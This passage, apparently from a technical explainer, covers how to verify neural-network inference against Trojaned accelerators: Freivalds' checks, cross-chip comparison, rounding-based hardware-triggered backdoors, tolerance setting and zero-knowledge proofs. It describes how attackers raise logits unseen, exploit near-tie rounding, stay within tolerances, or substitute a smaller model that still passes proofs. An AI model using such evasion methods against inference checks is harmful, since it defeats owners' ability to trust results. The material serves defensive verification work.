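F * (x + m + v) − F * m = F * x + F * v.

The enclave therefore needs Freivalds' check as well as the mask. It must also keep s secret, but Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that researchers had already found ways to extract secrets from SGX.

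### Which attacks each check would catch

A first-layer check catches noise in the image or a replaced image, but most of the other Trojans described earlier act after the first layer. The table assumes that the accelerator writes out the values it actually uses.

| What the Trojan changes | First-layer check | Check of every multiplication | Trusted processor also does the other steps and picks the class |
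|---|---|---|---|
| The image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights in a later layer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Values after a layer's multiplication | No | No | Yes |
| Logits or the label after the last multiplication | No | No | Yes |

Checking the arithmetic isn't enough on a chip that returns only a label (last row), because HAMLOCK can leave every multiplication correct and raise one logit just before the chip picks the class. If the chip returns the logits instead, a check of the last layer covers them, and the host can pick the class itself.

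Rerunning the entire network on a trusted processor covers every row, but for VGG-16 it takes 179 times as much arithmetic as recomputing the first layer. With the same amount of arithmetic, an owner could check the first layer of every frame or the whole network on one frame in 179. Checking the first layer is better if noise is the main worry, and checking the whole network is better if the owner doesn't know what to expect.

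None of these checks catches a backdoor in the model itself.

### Running the model on a second accelerator

An owner without a fast trusted processor could run the same input on a second accelerator from a different source. An attack would then go unnoticed only if both chips gave the same wrong answer. This is unlikely if their designs, factories and software are separate, but two brands may share a circuit-block supplier or a foundry. Running everything twice also doubles the cost, and a disagreement doesn't show which chip is wrong.

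Even chips that haven't been tampered with can return different results for the same calculation, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and each chip uses an order that suits its hardware. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1. One NVIDIA GPU, the A100, returned 0.99999994, and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

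In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Wen, Ma and colleagues compared chips from five makers. They built 100,000 test models from randomly combined pieces of about 4,000 real ones and counted two outputs as equal if they differed by at most 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. Agreement with an NVIDIA chip was 99.8% for AMD, 99.6% for Intel, 95% for Huawei and 86% for Apple. Some disagreements came from faulty software and unusual values such as infinities, so these rates don't measure rounding alone. The chips may also agree more often on ordinary models than on random combinations.

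Noise in the first layer should still stand out. For illustration, take noise of 0.17 on a rescaled image and a filter with 27 weights of average size 0.1. If the signs are random, the noise changes a typical output by about 0.09, more than 100 times the fixed part of that tolerance. A tolerance for the final scores is harder to choose, because small differences can grow or shrink from layer to layer.

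In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by setting a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, based on how much honest results differed across four NVIDIA GPUs. For transformers, these measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical worst case. They then simulated an attacker who adds small errors throughout the network while staying within the tolerances. The attacker never changed the answer under the measured tolerances, but succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts under the theoretical ones. The measured tolerances caused no false alarms in their tests.

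Language models add another source of variation because they usually pick each token partly at random. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and a trusted checker use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens then match. The checker can process a finished reply all at once, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating it. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). But small changes in one model's settings became harder to detect when its honest baseline included both A100s and H200s, a newer GPU. To catch a Trojan that replaces only occasional replies, the checker would have to pick one of those replies.

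### When rounding decides the answer

Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter a model to exploit the differences between chips that contain no Trojan. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture fell almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. Rounding then decided the label, so the same model labeled the picture differently on different GPUs.

The tests covered three networks on five NVIDIA GPU configurations. In almost every pairing, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time. It failed for one network on an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100, because the two gave bit-for-bit identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely show the change.

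An owner who compares only labels could therefore wrongly accuse a clean accelerator of tampering with the model. Comparing only scores can miss tampering, because the scores may be well within the tolerance even when the labels differ. The owner also needs to check the gap between the top two scores. If each score can differ by up to τ between honest chips, rounding can change the label only when the top two scores are no more than 2τ apart. With τ = 0.01, rounding cannot change the label if those scores are 7.30 and 7.10, but it could if they are 7.300 and 7.295.

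Scores that differ by more than τ suggest a problem in the chip or its software. If the scores agree but the labels don't, the decision was nearly a tie, and the owner should examine the model. Returning "no answer" for near ties keeps rounding from deciding the label, but an attacker could still exploit near ties to stop the system from answering.

A larger tolerance reduces false alarms, but it lets a malicious chip change results more without being caught, and more ordinary answers count as near ties. Whole-number arithmetic mostly removes the problem. The owner can also retrain the model slightly. In tests by Möller and colleagues, one training step on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Changing the number of images processed together was unreliable, and lower-precision arithmetic still left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working.

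### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm a computation without trusting the hardware that performed it or seeing the model's weights. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then writes the network as a list of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them. Much of the computation consists of sums, because each entry of a matrix product is a sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of random questions, so a sum of a million terms needs about 20 rounds.

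*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the speeds that developers reported for recent systems. The models, hardware and levels of security differ, so the rows show what is possible but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Model | Time or speed of proving | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for an input of 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
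| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per run | Server without a GPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per token | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens per minute | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens per minute | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

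Attestable is far faster than the others. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company had not disclosed its proof system by August 12, so outsiders couldn't review what its proofs guarantee.

Proving usually takes far longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, and the proof took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer. Checking a proof normally takes milliseconds to a few seconds. Proving can also require a lot of memory. With the 270-million-parameter model, DeepProve needed 60 GB of host memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024.

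Proving time doesn't always grow in proportion to model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained models, took 15.7 seconds to prove most of the work on 512 tokens for a model with 125 million parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 104 times as many, it took 130.6 seconds, or 8.3 times as long.

For image networks, Xia and colleagues cite BatchZK, which produced 9.52 proofs per second on a GPU. That is about a third of the rate needed to check every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second. BatchZK reaches this rate by working on many proofs at once, so each proof takes longer than the average of about a tenth of a second.

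A proof stops noise injection only if the person checking it supplies the clean image. If the prover commits to whatever image reached the accelerator, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong label, f(x + v), where x is the clean image and v is the noise. The proved computation must also match the one that produced the answer. Most provers convert the model to whole numbers, so a floating-point accelerator may give slightly different results. A malicious provider can also choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and the proof will still pass.

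A car maker that has the weights and a trusted processor can rerun a sample of frames, which is simpler than using proofs and takes much less computation. Proofs make more sense for a cloud customer who can't run the model or isn't allowed to have its weights.

Xia and colleagues suggest that providers commit to every computation but later prove only those that someone asks about or that are randomly selected. The sampling formula for frames then also applies to proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that proves only part of a single run. The provider commits to all the network's intermediate values, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. For the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the path took 12.4 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took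 388 seconds. Noise in the first layer's input changes so many values that most paths reaching that layer should expose it, but a path could easily miss a single altered logit.
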